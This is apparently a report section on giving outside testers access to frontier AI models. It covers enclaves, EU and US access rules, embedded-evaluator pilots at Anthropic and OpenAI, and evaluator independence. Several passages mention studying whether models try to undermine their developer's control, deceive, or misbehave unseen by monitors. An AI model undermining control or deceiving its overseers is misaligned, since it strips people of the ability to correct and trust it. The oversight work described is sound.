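Secure enclaves let an outside tester question a model without seeing its weights, while keeping the questions hidden from the developer. But a tester who receives only a score can't follow up on a surprising answer, and any further detail the enclave releases may reveal something about the model. Enclaves also depend on the security of the chip, and researchers have found flaws in it. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties currently have to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

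A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. It would stop a company from testing one model and releasing another. For now, these proofs require too much computation for routine use on the largest models.

In the meantime, a neutral third party could keep the session logs and open them only if an alarm went off. The developer would have to trust that party but would not need to see the questions.

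### Who can require access

Almost all the access that outside testers have received so far has been voluntary.

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Binding | The European Commission can demand access to a model |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary to sign | "Appropriate" access, information and time for outside evaluators |
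| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Voluntary | Government testing, including in classified settings |
| US framework for testing hacking abilities, August 2026 | Voluntary | Government testing of new models |
| Illinois's audit law | Binding on the developers it covers | Audits |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 12, 2026 | Voluntary | Evaluators who work inside the company |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator |

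The Commission's power is the strongest. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the law or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Since August it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent laboratories can't use this power themselves to gain access to a company's model.

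The code of practice covers those independent evaluators. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act. Under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks and most testing methods. The code doesn't define "appropriate" access to the model, except to say that it could follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match those phrases to their three levels, but this is their own interpretation, and a developer could defend a narrower one until the Commission or a court settles the matter.

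In the United States, a developer could withdraw from its agreement with CAISI without breaking the law. State laws are binding, but they may not give testers access to the model. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. An audit law such as Illinois's doesn't necessarily provide access either, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing the model.

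### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. The White House accord followed 17 days later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testers wanted this access. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before release, but a model can do harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. Testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

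This is a good argument for giving testers access sooner, but access would not guarantee that they noticed problems. OpenAI's own staff had employee access, and the company still failed to act on several warnings before the attack. Outside testers would help mainly if they had time to look where busy employees did not, and could report what they found to someone with the power to stop the work.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. It has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

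OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to look for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors.

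Apollo's access is narrower than an OpenAI employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, drawing on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that the access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo's team may talk to. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

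Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those are the models embedded evaluators are best placed to study. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see those results.

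Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues, correctly on the published terms, that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge of September 12. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, so it is too soon to tell whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is still preparing to fulfill it. Neither evaluator can finish its work this year, because Transluce's six weeks run into January and Apollo's four months end later.

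### Does deeper access get past the stand-ins?

Structured access deals well with missing permission and with secrecy. An invited tester can jailbreak a model without losing her account, and a government specialist can ask classified questions that the company never sees. But testers still can't cause a pandemic or a blackout to check their results. A biology tester who can see every document and internal signal still has to use written questions or a harmless virus, and a hacking tester still needs a closed network. Deeper access improves the measurement of the model but doesn't show how that measurement relates to harm in the world.

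With more time, external testers could use better substitutes for dangerous experiments. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would take about 40 working days, twice the period in the European code, plus months of preparation. If a developer gave a biology team three or four months, they could find out before release whether the model helped novices do laboratory work, without anyone handling a dangerous organism. The trial would still need far more participants than Active Site had and would use a substitute virus.

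Embedded evaluators can sometimes study the real thing instead of a substitute. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine control during internal use, and it can check this against records of what the models did in real work. For the same reason, METR can examine a real training run. As with any records, a monitor may have missed something, and a very rare event may not have happened yet. Testers therefore still need stand-ins to study what people might do with a model, but need them less to study what a model does inside the company that built it.

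### Testers whom the developer chooses and pays

In nearly all these arrangements, the company being evaluated chooses its evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it would find it awkward to publish a report that hurt its partner's sales.

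Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, raises a similar question at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The work could be useful, but it is closer to consulting than to independent oversight.

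The usual reply, that companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, is only a partial answer. Those accountants work under legal rules on conflicts of interest and a regulator can punish them, but AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying the field needs "a viable business model".

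Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing payment. Transluce is not charging for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. But unpaid testers can still depend on developers for access. An organization that exists to examine the newest models needs developers to keep inviting it, so it has a reason to be tactful in public.

Employees may have a similar reason to be careful. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, two of whom believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff and will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

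Testers can partly address limits on their access by disclosing the terms. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Readers can then discount a reassuring report if the company withheld important evidence. This works only if refusals have consequences for the company, and disclosure may not deter a company whose customers are eager to buy.

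The small size of the testing team is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower task, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Six people could plausibly test four claims in four months. A developer might offer only the claims it expects to survive, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

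A stronger remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign an evaluator to each company for a fixed term. The evaluator could then write a critical report without losing income or its next assignment. The public body would also need the legal power to set the terms of access, because otherwise a company could accept its assigned evaluator but show it very little.
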